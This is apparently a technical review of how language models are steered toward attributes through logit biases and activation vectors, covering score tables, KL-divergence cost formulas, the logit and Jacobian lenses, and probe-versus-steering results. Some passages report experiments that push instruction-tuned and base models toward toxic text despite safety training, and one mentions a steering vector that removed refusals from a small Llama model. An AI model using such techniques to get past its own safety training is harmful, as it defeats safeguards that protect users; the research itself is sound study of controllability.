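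In An and colleagues' score table for toxicity, "stupid" scores 30 and several swear words score above 25, while no token scores above 14 for any reading level or politeness class. The toxicity scores come from a different collection of text, so the scales aren't strictly comparable. Despite the high toxicity scores, An and Han induced toxic text in only 15.4% of attempts, while 92.5% of their attempts at non-toxic text succeeded. On the toxic target, their activation steering baseline succeeded in 3.5% of attempts, and a plain instruction did best, at 30.0%.

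The 92.5% is weak evidence of control, because An and Han don't report how often the models write non-toxic text without steering. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions, presumably write non-toxic text most of the time anyway. Steering seems to have a modest effect in both directions. On Perspective, which automatically rates toxicity from 0 to 1, texts steered toward toxicity averaged 0.244 and texts steered away from it averaged 0.146.

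An and Han attribute the failure to the models. They argue that safety training has made instruction-tuned models strongly resistant to toxic text, and note that a widely used instruction dataset includes safety examples. Such training would make offensive words very unlikely before any steering. If a word has a probability of 1 in 100,000, multiplying its odds by 270 raises it to only about 0.3%.

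But a plain request for toxic text succeeded twice as often as the token bias, so the models' resistance was far from complete, and the method must account for part of the difficulty. The highest-scoring toxic token in An and colleagues' table is "you", at 39.7, and "her", "I", "my" and "like" all score above 20. If An and Han's table is similar, the cap on scores gave "you" and the worst swear word the same bias, and the model could follow that bias by using pronouns.

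Results from base models, which have had no instruction or safety training, fit An and Han's explanation better. SWAI on base Llama models produced toxic text in 38.5% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for prompting. The paper also reports that accuracy rose from 50% to 78%, but these accuracies are not comparable because the figures imply that half of the prompted texts had a toxic target and only about a third of the steered ones did. The increase from 15.4% to 38.5% is in the direction we would expect if safety training makes it harder to steer models toward toxic text. However, the models also changed from diffusion to autoregressive, and the bias from scaled to equal.

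Avrahami and Nachmani (2026), in *ILRR*, came closer to separating the method from the model. They steered the base version of LLaDA-8B, whose instruction-tuned version An and Han used. Their method needs a reference text that has the desired attribute. At each denoising step, it masks the reference to the same degree as the unfinished output, runs both through the model, and moves the output's activations toward the reference's:

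$$h_x \leftarrow h_x + \alpha\,\big(A(h_y) - A(h_x)\big)$$

Here $h_x$ and $h_y$ are the activations of the output and the reference, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. $A$ averages over neighbouring positions, which blurs individual words and keeps what they have in common. The baselines generate several drafts, or several versions of an unfinished draft, and keep those that score best. Avrahami and Nachmani also tested MDLM, an earlier and much smaller diffusion model. The table shows the percentage of 50-token continuations that a classifier labelled as toxic or positive.

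| Model | Method | Toxic | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | Best of several drafts | 1.9 | 36.7 |
| MDLM | Strongest baseline | 3.8 | 37.4 |
| MDLM | ILRR | 15.9 | 65.2 |
| LLaDA-8B-Base | Best of several drafts | 2.4 | 48.2 |
| LLaDA-8B-Base | Strongest baseline | 9.0 | 69.4 |
| LLaDA-8B-Base | ILRR | 71.2 | 100.0 |

The success rate for toxicity ranges from 2.4% to 71.2% across methods on the same base model, and from 15.9% to 71.2% across models with the same method. A lack of safety training is evidently not enough to make toxicity easy to induce, since the strongest baseline on LLaDA-8B-Base did worse than DLM-SWAI on the instruction-tuned models. However, these tests used different opening phrases and judges, and no one has reported results for DLM-SWAI on LLaDA-8B-Base, which would be a more natural comparison.

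Toxicity is harder to achieve than positive sentiment in every row, and much of the difference may arise because toxic text is rare even in base models. On MDLM, ILRR multiplied the odds of toxic text by about ten relative to picking the best of several drafts, and the odds of positive text by about three. By this measure, toxicity responded more strongly to steering, but its success rate was still far lower. Success rates like those of An and Han depend on both how common an attribute was before steering and how much steering changed that.

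How often unsteered text shows an attribute also depends on the prompt. When Avrahami and Nachmani used 791 openings chosen for their toxicity, unsteered LLaDA-8B-Base produced toxic continuations 40.9% of the time. Steering toward safe references reduced this to 8.0%.

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found the same resistance to toxicity in autoregressive models. They added steering vectors to thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as the models wrote summaries. Topic, sentiment and readability responded well. Toxicity appeared only at strengths of about 2 or more, where the text often broke down into repeated toxic words. On Llama 3B, adding an instruction to the vector produced toxic summaries at moderate strengths without a complete breakdown. The paper attributes the resistance to safety training. That is plausible, but summaries of dialogues, news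 and scientific articles hardly ever call for insults, and this rarity could explain the same result. The experiment had no base models to help separate the two explanations.

### Changing the training and keeping the attribute fixed

One way to test how training affects steerability is to steer a model toward the same attribute after different amounts of training. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) did this for cultural values in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, using prompts to steer. Each of their questions describes an everyday decision with two reasonable options, such as an individualist and a collectivist one. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, and tested during training whether the models would still choose either side when told to.

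At first the models followed both instructions well. As training went on, they increasingly chose the trained side regardless of the instruction, even on questions about work and family, which the training had left out. When the models had to answer in their own words, their ability to follow the instructions declined later in training. The attributes, questions and instructions had stayed the same, so the training must have caused the decline.

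Refusal explained only a small part of the steering failures. Dierking and colleagues also asked the models which option matched a given value, and on most of the questions where steering failed, the models could no longer identify it. Further training on this recognition task alone restored much of the lost steerability, while the models mostly kept their new default. Steering may therefore fail because a model has lost a distinction it needs. An and Han's phrase "internal resistance" suggests a different cause, in which the model could write the text but does not. The experiment used deliberately one-sided training and steered only by prompt, so it cannot show which cause applies when a token bias interacts with safety training.

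Less training does not always make a model easier to steer. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), which introduces a method for steering honesty, compared checkpoints of OLMo 3, a model family that comes with a saved copy from each stage of training. On the branch trained for chat and safety, the steering score fell from 1.8 to 0.3 over the later stages. On the branch trained for reasoning, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2 and then rose to 6.4. The base model scored 0.0, possibly because it had not learned to follow instructions. All of these scores are low, and the differences between them may not mean much.

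## Why would a token-level push work for some attributes and fail for others?

In theory, an attribute spread over hundreds of weak cues can be as easy to steer as one with a few strong cues. How much steering has to change a model's output depends on the total evidence the tokens carry, and many weak cues can add up to as much evidence as one strong cue. In practice, weak cues cause trouble because they are hard to measure and easy to distort when they are converted into a bias. Some attributes do not affect token frequencies at all, and for those no amount of data helps.

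### The smallest change that shifts an attribute

Good steering shifts the attribute and changes everything else as little as possible. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model writes text $x$ without steering, and $q(x)$ the probability with steering. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero if steering changes nothing and large if steering favours texts that the model would rarely write. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, report that the word "amazing" appears in about one in a thousand texts from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Suppose steering makes every text contain "amazing" but keeps the relative probabilities of the texts that already did. Each of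 those texts becomes 1,000 times as likely, so the KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. For "Wikileaks", which appears in 8 texts in 100,000, it is 9.4 nats.

Keeping the divergence from the original model small protects the quality of the text. When Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write very positive text without this constraint, it produced lines like "This beautiful beautiful quality production quality high quality".

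They therefore asked which distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original model among all those in which the attribute has a chosen average. The question generalises the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, and the answer comes from information theory. If $r(x)$ is a score for how strongly text $x$ shows the attribute, the best choice is an exponential tilt of the original distribution:

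$$q_\lambda(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad Z(\lambda) = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}$$

The steering strength $\lambda$ sets how far the average moves, and $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Texts with equal scores keep their relative probabilities.

Differentiating $\log Z$ once gives the average score under steering, and differentiating again gives the variance of the score:

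$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log Z(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\lambda}[r] = m(\lambda), \qquad m'(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\lambda}[r^2] - m(\lambda)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_{q_\lambda}(r)$$

The average score therefore rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores. Tilting only reweights texts that the model could already write, so if they all had the same score, reweighting them would not change the average.

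The cost follows in two steps. Since $\log(q_\lambda/p) = \lambda r - \log Z$, the divergence is $\lambda m(\lambda) - \log Z(\lambda)$, and its derivative is $\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_{q_\lambda}(r)$. For a small push the variance stays close to its original value $\sigma^2$. The average then moves by $D \approx \lambda\sigma^2$ and the divergence is about $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

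*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that this formula is exact when the scores follow a normal distribution. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh and Nitsure, 2024) proves that it is a lower bound if the scores' tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. In that bound, $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the scores' spread and can exceed their variance.

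The formula is only approximate for large shifts. Khalifa and colleagues started with a version of GPT-2 that wrote biographies, 7.4% of them about women, and aimed to raise that share to 50%. If a biography scores 1 when it is about a woman and 0 otherwise, the formula gives a minimum KL divergence from the original model of 1.3 nats. The true minimum is 0.65 nats, because the variance of the score rises from 0.07 to 0.25 as the share approaches 50%, so each further increase adds less divergence than the formula predicts.

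The divergence grows with the square of the shift, so doubling the shift about quadruples the divergence. This helps explain why over-steering sets in so quickly. When An and colleagues raised SWAI's boost from 1.0 to 1.5, accuracy on reading level rose from 64.7% to 84.5%. Accuracy fell at 2.0 and 2.5, which they attribute to words that fit the context less well.

### Many weak cues can cost as little as one strong cue

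Now suppose that each token $v$ has a weight $w(v)$, the log of the ratio between its frequency in text with the attribute and its frequency in text without it. A text's score is the sum of its tokens' weights. Suppose also that the model chooses each token independently. Real models do not, but the assumption isolates the effect of spreading the evidence across tokens.

Tilting then multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\lambda w(v)}$, up to a constant, which is the same as adding $\lambda w(v)$ to its logit. A fixed logit bias is therefore the ideal push in this case. The variance of the score is the number of tokens times the variance for one token. The cost formula depends only on this total, so it doesn't matter whether the variance comes from one token with a large weight or from thousands with small ones.

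The table compares two hypothetical attributes in texts of 100 tokens. For both, the score has a standard deviation of about 3, and steering raises the average score by 3, which multiplies the odds that the text has the attribute by about 20.

| | One strong cue | Many weak cues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 for one token, 0 for all others | 0.3 for half of the text, −0.3 for the other half |
| Favoured tokens per 100, before | 1 | 50 |
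| Favoured tokens per 100, after | 2 | 55 |
| Cost by the formula, in nats | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exact cost, in nats | 0.39 | 0.50 |

One attribute needs something like an extra "thanks", while the other needs five slightly different word choices. The strong cue takes a slightly smaller push because its variance grows as it becomes more common, but this difference is small compared with the tenfold difference in weights.

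Attributes with weak token cues are harder to steer in short texts, because there are fewer tokens over which the cues can add up. With weights of 0.03 and −0.03, raising the score of a 100-token text by 3 would require every token to come from the favoured half, a KL divergence of 69 nats from the unsteered model. In a 10,000-token text, the same increase would require a divergence of only 0.5 nats. Formality should therefore be much easier to steer in a report than in a one-line reply.

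This partly supports and partly undermines An and Han's claim. An attribute is easy to steer if its tokens carry a lot of evidence in total, but the highest score in a table is a poor guide to that total. A better guide would be how well all the token counts together classify whole texts.

Steering also depends on how much the score varies in the model's own output, which may differ from how much it varies in the labelled texts. If one text in 200 is toxic, a score of 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic text has a variance of 0.005, compared with 0.25 if half the texts are toxic. This helps explain why toxic text was hard to induce despite its strong cues.

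### Weak cues take a lot of text to measure

In practice nobody knows the weights, so a score table has to estimate them from labelled text. Suppose a token occurs $c$ times in each of two corpora. If the measured log-odds difference is $d$, the z-score, which is $d$ divided by its standard error, becomes

$$z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{1/c + 1/c}} = d\sqrt{\frac{c}{2}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{2z^2}{d^2}$$

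A token that is 3% more frequent in one corpus than in another has a log-odds difference of about 0.03. To reach a z-score of 3, it must occur about 20,000 times in each corpus. If it makes up 0.1% of the text, that takes 20 million tokens per corpus. A token with a log-odds difference of 3 is about 20 times as frequent in one corpus as in the other. If the corpora are equally large, 21 occurrences in one and 1 in the other are enough to reach a z-score of about 3.

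The reading-level collection averages about 128,000 words per level, so a word that makes up 0.1% of it occurs about 130 times at each level. To score 3 for one level, the word would have to be 38% more frequent there than at the other two. Smaller differences in the use of such words are likely to score below 3, even if many words share them.

Steering does not need every score to be statistically significant, though, since errors in many scores partly cancel out. What matters is how well the estimated score of a whole text tracks its true score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if one steers by one score and measures the result with another, the change equals a covariance under the original model. The covariance is between the measured score and the factor by which steering reweights each text. For a small push, this means

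$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{D^2}{2\rho^2\sigma^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores across the model's texts. If the correlation is 0.5, the same shift in the true attribute costs four times as much.

For a diffuse attribute whose cues are all equally frequent and equally strong, $1/\rho^2$ is $1 + 1/z^2$, where $z$ is the z-score that a typical cue would have without sampling error. With a log-odds difference of 0.03 and 200 occurrences per corpus, $z$ is 0.3 and $1/\rho^2$ is about 12, compared with a minimum of 1. It falls to about 2 with 2,000 occurrences and 1.11 with 20,000. Poorly measured cues are thus a much bigger obstacle than weak ones. A table can be useful even while its scores are low, so counting tokens that score above 3, as An and Han did, can miss much of what it contains.

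Errors in the score matter more as the push gets stronger. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gap between steering by a flawed score and by the true one grows exponentially with both the error and the strength. An and Han obtained an extreme case at high strength, a string of repeated "for you".

### Turning scores into a bias

The ideal bias is proportional to a token's weight, which is a log-odds difference. DLM-SWAI instead uses z-scores, which also grow with the token's frequency. Suppose one common word carries half of an attribute's evidence, and a hundred words with the same weight, each one hundredth as common, carry the other half. The ideal bias is the same for all these words, but a bias proportional to the z-score is ten times as large for the common word as for each rare one, and its correlation with the true score falls to 0.77. Producing the same shift in the attribute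 then requires about two thirds more KL divergence from the unsteered model.

An advantage of favouring common words is that their scores are more reliable. With a small corpus, giving less weight to rare tokens may help more by reducing noise than it hurts by ignoring real cues. This is a reason to use plain log-odds only where labelled text is plentiful.

Clipping changes only the strong scores. On the politeness data, An and Han got higher accuracy with a cap of 8 than with lower or higher caps. They suggest that a higher cap lets outliers among the rare tokens dominate. But in An and colleagues' table for the same data, the scores above 8 for Polite belong to common words such as "help", "for" and "you". It seems more likely that a higher cap pushes these few words too hard.

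SWAI discards much more information by boosting the top half of the candidate tokens equally. If the candidates' scores follow a normal distribution, this split has a correlation of 0.80 with the original scores, and the same steering effect requires 57% more distortion of the model's output distribution. If all the weights have the same size and differ only in sign, as in the weak-cue example above, the split loses no information. This crude rule therefore suits diffuse attributes rather well, while a rule that boosted only the top few tokens would drop most of their cues.

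Some of the tokens that SWAI boosts are missing from the table of scores, so there is no evidence linking them to the target attribute. For reading level, 80 to 85% of the boosted tokens had positive scores, and nearly all the others were missing. For politeness, which had less text to count, only 63 to 71% had positive scores and 28 to 36% were missing. A larger corpus would provide scores for many of the missing tokens.

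### An attribute with no token cues

More text does not help with an attribute that depends on context. Suppose a user asks, in one of two ways, about an essay that still contains mistakes. A sycophantic reply tells the user what they hope to hear, while an honest one says that the essay has mistakes.

| Question | Reply "yes" | Reply "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "It's free of mistakes now, isn't it?" | Sycophantic | Honest |
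| "I've checked it twice. Are there any mistakes left?" | Honest | Sycophantic |

If a collection contains 100 replies of each of the four kinds, "yes" occurs 100 times in sycophantic replies and 100 times in honest ones. The same is true of "no", so both words have a log-odds difference of zero, and they still would with a million replies of each kind. But anyone who sees the question and the reply together can classify all four kinds without error.

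Sycophancy here depends on how the reply relates to the question. A table of token scores only adds up a separate contribution from each token, so it cannot capture that relationship. The correlation $\rho$ in the cost formula is therefore zero for every possible table, and pushing the model toward "yes" or "no" does not change the average sycophancy.

Suppose "yes" is the sycophantic answer to one question and "no" is the sycophantic answer to another, and the model originally says "yes" to each half the time. Adding 1 to the logit of "yes" raises its share to 73% on both questions. Sycophancy then rises to 73% on the first question and falls to 27% on the second, so the average stays at 50% even though the model has changed by 0.11 nats per reply. The ideal push would raise "yes" after the first question and lower it after the second.

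The result would be very different if 80% of both the sycophantic and the honest replies answered the question about being free of mistakes. "Yes" would then make up 80% of the sycophantic replies and 20% of the honest ones, a log-odds difference of 2.8. By An and Han's measure, "Yes" would be an excellent cue, and steering would succeed on similar test questions. On a set with the opposite mix, the same bias toward "Yes" would make the model more honest. A high score can therefore reflect which prompts were collected, and a test with prompts from the same source would not reveal the problem.

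Most attributes, such as politeness with its ambiguous cue "why", fall between this example and purely additive evidence. In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) approximated attributes by giving each token one weight and multiplying the weights, which is the same as adding their logarithms. They found that this works better for some attributes than for others.

### The ideal push depends on what comes next

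A fixed bias can fall short even if the evidence is additive, because tokens in real text depend on one another. Choosing "Sir" after "Dear" makes a formal sign-off more likely at the end of the letter. The token therefore adds its own evidence of formality and also changes the evidence that later tokens are likely to add.

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, derive the ideal push for an autoregressive model from the exponential tilt. In the notation used here, the ideal bias for token $v$ after a given beginning is

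$$b^*(v \mid \text{beginning}) = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda r(x)} \mid \text{beginning},\, v\right]$$

The expectation is over all the ways the unsteered model might finish the text after $v$. If $r$ is a sum of token weights, $b^*$ is the sum of three terms: $\lambda w(v)$, a term for the tokens that may follow, and a constant that does not affect the choice. A score table supplies only $\lambda w(v)$.

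Weng and colleagues' method, TRACE, also includes a term for future text. It trains a hidden Markov model, which is much simpler than the language model, to imitate the language model's output. The expected effect of all possible continuations can be computed exactly for this simpler model. The classifier still has just one weight per token, but the push on a token now varies with the context. In tests on reducing toxicity with GPT-2 Large and Gemma 2B, TRACE did better than methods that require much more training or sampling, and it slowed generation by only about 10%. A score table is therefore limited partly because it doesn't look ahead, and look-ahead can be added without a richer definition of the attribute.

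Cohen and colleagues prove that a single fixed bias is optimal if the ideal push is the same in every context, apart from a constant added to all the logits. They also prove a guarantee for cases where this holds only approximately:

$$\text{gain} \;\ge\; \frac{V}{R}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda R}\right) - R\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{T}{8}}$$

The gain is the increase in the average reward, the score that steering is meant to raise. $V$ is the reward's average variance for a given prompt, $R$ is the reward's range and $T$ is the number of tokens. The mismatch $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the distance between the fixed bias and the ideal one in any context. As in the cost formula, more variance makes a larger gain possible.

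The guarantee is weak for texts of ordinary length. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $V$ is at most 0.25. For an answer of 1,024 tokens, the theorem then guarantees an improvement only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.022. A single token whose bias is off by 0.03 in one context would violate this condition. The theorem shows what would make a fixed bias work, but we can't use it to predict whether a particular bias will.

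### Testing one fixed bias on correctness and length

Cohen and colleagues therefore also tested fixed biases on the correctness of answers to mathematics problems. Correctness seems an unsuitable target for a fixed bias because it depends on context, in this case the problem. They let Llama 3.1 8B answer many problems and recorded which tokens occurred in correct answers. To keep common tokens from dominating, they divided each occurrence by the probability that the model had given it. The resulting bias was the same for every problem and at every step.

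Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1% on 5,000 competition problems from MATH, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points on each figure. It rose from 22.2% to 28.9% on a set of difficult science questions, but the set has only 45 questions, so the gain is three correct answers. A version that gave groups of similar words the same bias stayed close to the original model, which suggests that the useful signal belongs to particular tokens.

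A fixed bias cannot encode the answer to each problem, so the improvement must have another source. Cohen and colleagues found that the bias raised the probability of mathematical formatting, small digits, words such as "Final" and "answer", and end-of-text markers in the model's answers. It lowered the probability of "Question", "Lesson" and "Explanation", words that tend to begin a new exercise or a tutorial. They interpret this to mean that the bias makes answers tidier and keeps them on topic. Some of what makes an answer correct is the same for every problem, and a fixed bias can improve that part.

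They then used the same approach to shorten answers while keeping accuracy close to the original. Length seems much better suited to a fixed bias, since ending early looks similar in every answer, but the effect was still modest. For comparison, they fine-tuned the models with reinforcement learning, which changed about ten million parameters. The table shows the average answer length in tokens.

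| Model | Original | Fixed bias | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 316 | 299 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 941 | 864 | 466 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,018 | 1,018 | 276 |

The learned bias also shows how noisy such estimates can be. When shortening answers, it most favoured the token "Personal", which has no obvious link to brevity and probably comes from fragments of web pages. It also favoured the label "AC" for a line in a geometry problem and worked against "AB". Rare tokens are the main difficulty, because dividing by a tiny probability can turn one chance occurrence into a large estimate. The model had produced only about 28.5% of the vocabulary at the positions Cohen and colleagues sampled, so they had no direct evidence about the rest.

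More data would correct accidental biases like the one on "Personal", but not the one on "Check". The bias strongly suppresses "Check" because the word often begins a passage in which the model verifies its answer. Some of these passages are padding, and others catch a mistake. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the answer so far is right, but the bias on "Check" is the same either way.

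## Does steering a model's internal activations also depend on the output tokens?

A steering vector can change the text only by changing the logits, and it seems to work best when it already points toward particular tokens. But it enters the model earlier than a logit bias does, so later layers can combine it with what the model has computed about the prompt. The same vector can therefore make different tokens more likely in different contexts, which could free activation steering from the limits of a score table.

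### How a steering vector reaches the logits

Each layer adds its output to the activations it receives. A steering vector that enters at one layer is therefore still present at the last, together with the changes it caused on the way. The model then rescales the final activations $h_L$ to a standard size and multiplies them by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L)$$

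Here $z$ is the list of all logits. A token's logit is high when the activations point in a similar direction to its row.

Suppose we add $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ after the last layer and ignore the rescaling. The logits become

$$W_U(h_L + \alpha\mathbf{v}) = z + \alpha\,W_U\mathbf{v}$$

The extra term is one number per token and doesn't depend on the prompt, so steering at the last layer is close to adding a fixed logit bias, with $W_U\mathbf{v}$ as the score table. This table is less flexible than one built from word counts, because the steering vector can't set every token's score independently. In Gemma 2 2B, the vector has only 2,304 entries, while the vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens.

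The logit lens applies the same last step to activations from an earlier layer $\ell$, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 to show how a model's prediction develops from layer to layer. When applied to a steering vector, it lists the tokens that the vector directly promotes. The method relies on every layer representing a word in the same direction as the last layer, and early layers often don't.

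Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change at layer $\ell$ shifts the final activations at the same and later positions, and average over a thousand prompts to obtain a matrix $J_\ell$. The average effect of a steering vector on the logits is then roughly $W_U J_\ell \mathbf{v}$. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out. On GPT-2, however, the blog post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that the Jacobian lens recovered the model's next token less well than the logit lens at all 11 layers.

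On average, then, a vector from any layer still amounts to a table of token scores. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) offers some evidence that these tables can be similar across layers. It trained steering vectors at different layers of Llama 3.1 8B to improve reasoning, and nearly all of them shifted the final activations in a similar direction. Only a vector at the last layer worked differently. In another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector pointed toward tokens such as "To" and "So".

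### Predicting which answers a vector can produce

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the logit lens to predict how well steering works. The main tests use prompts whose correct answer is a single token. Billa built 25 families of these prompts, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "solid" and "liquid". Billa could compare steering across 24 of the families.

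For each layer, Billa computed linear accessibility, the share of a family's $N$ prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct answer $t_i$ above every other token:

$$A_{\mathrm{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_v\, \mathrm{lens}\big(h_\ell^{(i)}\big)_v = t_i\right]$$

The steering vector was the average activation for prompts that shared an answer, such as "Europe", minus the average for the remaining prompts. Billa added this vector to the activations for the remaining prompts and measured how much the probability of "Europe" rose.

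Families with higher peak accessibility were easier to steer. The rank correlation between peak accessibility and the largest rise in probability was 0.86 to 0.91 on five models, from Qwen2.5 1.5B to Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows some of the families on Gemma 2 2B.

| Answers | Peak accessibility | Largest rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.41 | 0.198 |
| metal / wood | 0.38 | 0.167 |
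| solid / liquid | 0.21 | 0.146 |
| plant / animal | 0.49 | 0.038 |
| even / odd | 0.27 | 0.006 |
| positive / negative | 0.13 | 0.019 |
| dangerous / safe | 0.00 | 0.001 |

Families with low peak accessibility inflate the correlation. Half of the 24 peak at about 0.1 or less on Gemma, and most of those hardly respond to steering. The correlation is only 0.52 among the other 12, and 0.50 across nine families on Pythia 2.8B. With so few families, either figure could be due to chance. The correlation stays at 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.86 on Qwen2.5 7B. Billa attributes the difference to model size, but the smallest of the five models, Qwen2.5 1.5B, has the highest correlation, 0.93.

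Accessibility also depends on whether the model would have given the right answer. In a separate set of less uniform tasks, the lens found the correct answer for at most 17% of the prompts that Gemma got wrong, but for 47 to 95% of those it got right. "Dangerous" and "safe" may score zero because the model would have said something else. The model's accuracy might predict steering about as well as accessibility does.

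Another problem is that Billa added each vector at its original length, and the lengths vary widely. On Gemma, the vector for continents has a length of 112, the one for parity (even or odd) 14, and the one for natural or artificial things 2.4. As with DLM-SWAI, concepts that the model separates weakly also received a weaker push.

Parity is one of two families that Billa discusses as failures. The lens often finds the right answer, but when the steering vector is passed through the unembedding matrix, "odd" ranks below 13,000th place, whereas the continent vector's target ranks third. The parity vector is also short, but that explains only part of the failure. For small pushes, the effect grows in proportion to the vector's length, and the disturbance to unrelated prompts grows with the square of the length. By that rule, a parity vector long enough to cause as much disturbance as the continent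 vector would raise "odd" by about 0.03, compared with 0.20 for the continent.

The lens can score well without distinguishing between the two answers, which may explain other misses. Each family has two equally common answers, so a lens that ranked "plant" first on every prompt would score 0.5. The plants-and-animals family scores 0.49 but steers poorly.

The other failure is gender, with the answers "he" and "she". In the text, Billa reports a rise of only 0.012 and explains that "she" already had a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for an increase. But the paper's results table lists the rise as 0.151, which is among the larger effects. The explanation is also doubtful, because a small increase in a token's logit changes its probability most when that probability is close to 0.5.

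All 25 families have single-word answers. Billa also steered longer completions in two demonstrations. In one, adding a "Paris" vector to prompts about London led Gemma to place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". The other removed refusals from a small Llama model, but its predictor was how well the activations separated, so it didn't test accessibility.

The idea that accessibility can predict control of style or character is therefore a conjecture. Billa's comparison of five dissimilar tasks, including arithmetic, geography and analogies, counts against it, because accessibility did not predict which task steered best (a correlation of 0.18). Billa attributes this to differences in format and in the number of possible answers. Politeness, formality and sycophancy differ from one another at least as much, so accessibility may not predict which of them steers best either.

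### Readable concepts that do not steer

Accessibility also predicted which layer to steer. In the five dissimilar tasks on Gemma, accessibility was zero in layers 0 to 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering at layer 13, the middle of the model, had almost no effect. Accessibility and steering's effect both rise with depth, which inflates the correlation between them, but it was still 0.51 after Billa controlled for depth.

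Probe accuracy did not show which layers could be steered. It was above 93% at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. For sequences such as months of the year, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. For arithmetic, the difference was small, with increases of 0.113 at the layer where the probe was most accurate and 0.130 at the best layer.

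The 93% may be less impressive than it sounds, because only 10 of the 433 sequences had the target answer, "November". If the probe's task was to separate these from the rest, it could be right 98% of the time by always predicting "no".

Sadeghi and Becker provide better evidence, because they used a measure that does not reward such guessing and compared directions when they disturbed unrelated text equally. The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in three models. The difference between the class means, which is the usual steering vector, detected these attributes much less well, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. But the best probe steered truthfulness only 21 to 64% as strongly as the mean difference did, and the two steered sentiment about equally well.

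A probe can detect an attribute well even if adding its direction to the activations doesn't change the text. Suppose activations consist of just two numbers. The first differs by 3 on average between texts with and without the attribute, with a standard deviation of 3 within each group. The second differs by only 0.3, but its standard deviation is 0.1. The second number is the better detector because the groups are three standard deviations apart instead of one. The optimal probe divides each difference by the variance, so it gives the numbers weights of 0.33 and 30. Adding the probe's direction to the activations therefore changes almost only the second number. If the later layers use only the first, the text stays the same.

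Real models do ignore many directions. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They represented each concept by a set of tokens and showed that a small push $\mathbf{v}$ changes the total probability of those tokens by approximately

$$\sigma_p(J\mathbf{v})\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,\,J\mathbf{v})$$

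Here $J\mathbf{v}$ is the change in the logits that the push causes in the given context, and $r$ is 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The three factors have names:

- **Capacity**, $\sigma_p(J\mathbf{v})$, measures how much the push changes the output at all. It is high in only about 23 to 47 independent directions, roughly 1% of the total.
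- **Responsiveness**, $\sigma_p(r)$, equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, where $P$ is the concept's current probability. It is 0.46 when $P$ is 30% and 0.01 when $P$ is 0.01%.
- **Alignment** is the correlation. It is positive if the push raises the concept's tokens more than others and negative if it favours the others.

Shafran and Geva then steered the models on 16,000 web texts. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make the concept less likely. Low responsiveness is another way to describe why toxic text was hard to induce. While the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5% of the vocabulary. Although this limit is loose (2.5% of Gemma's vocabulary is 6,400 tokens), the result means that steering mostly raises the probability of words that already fit.

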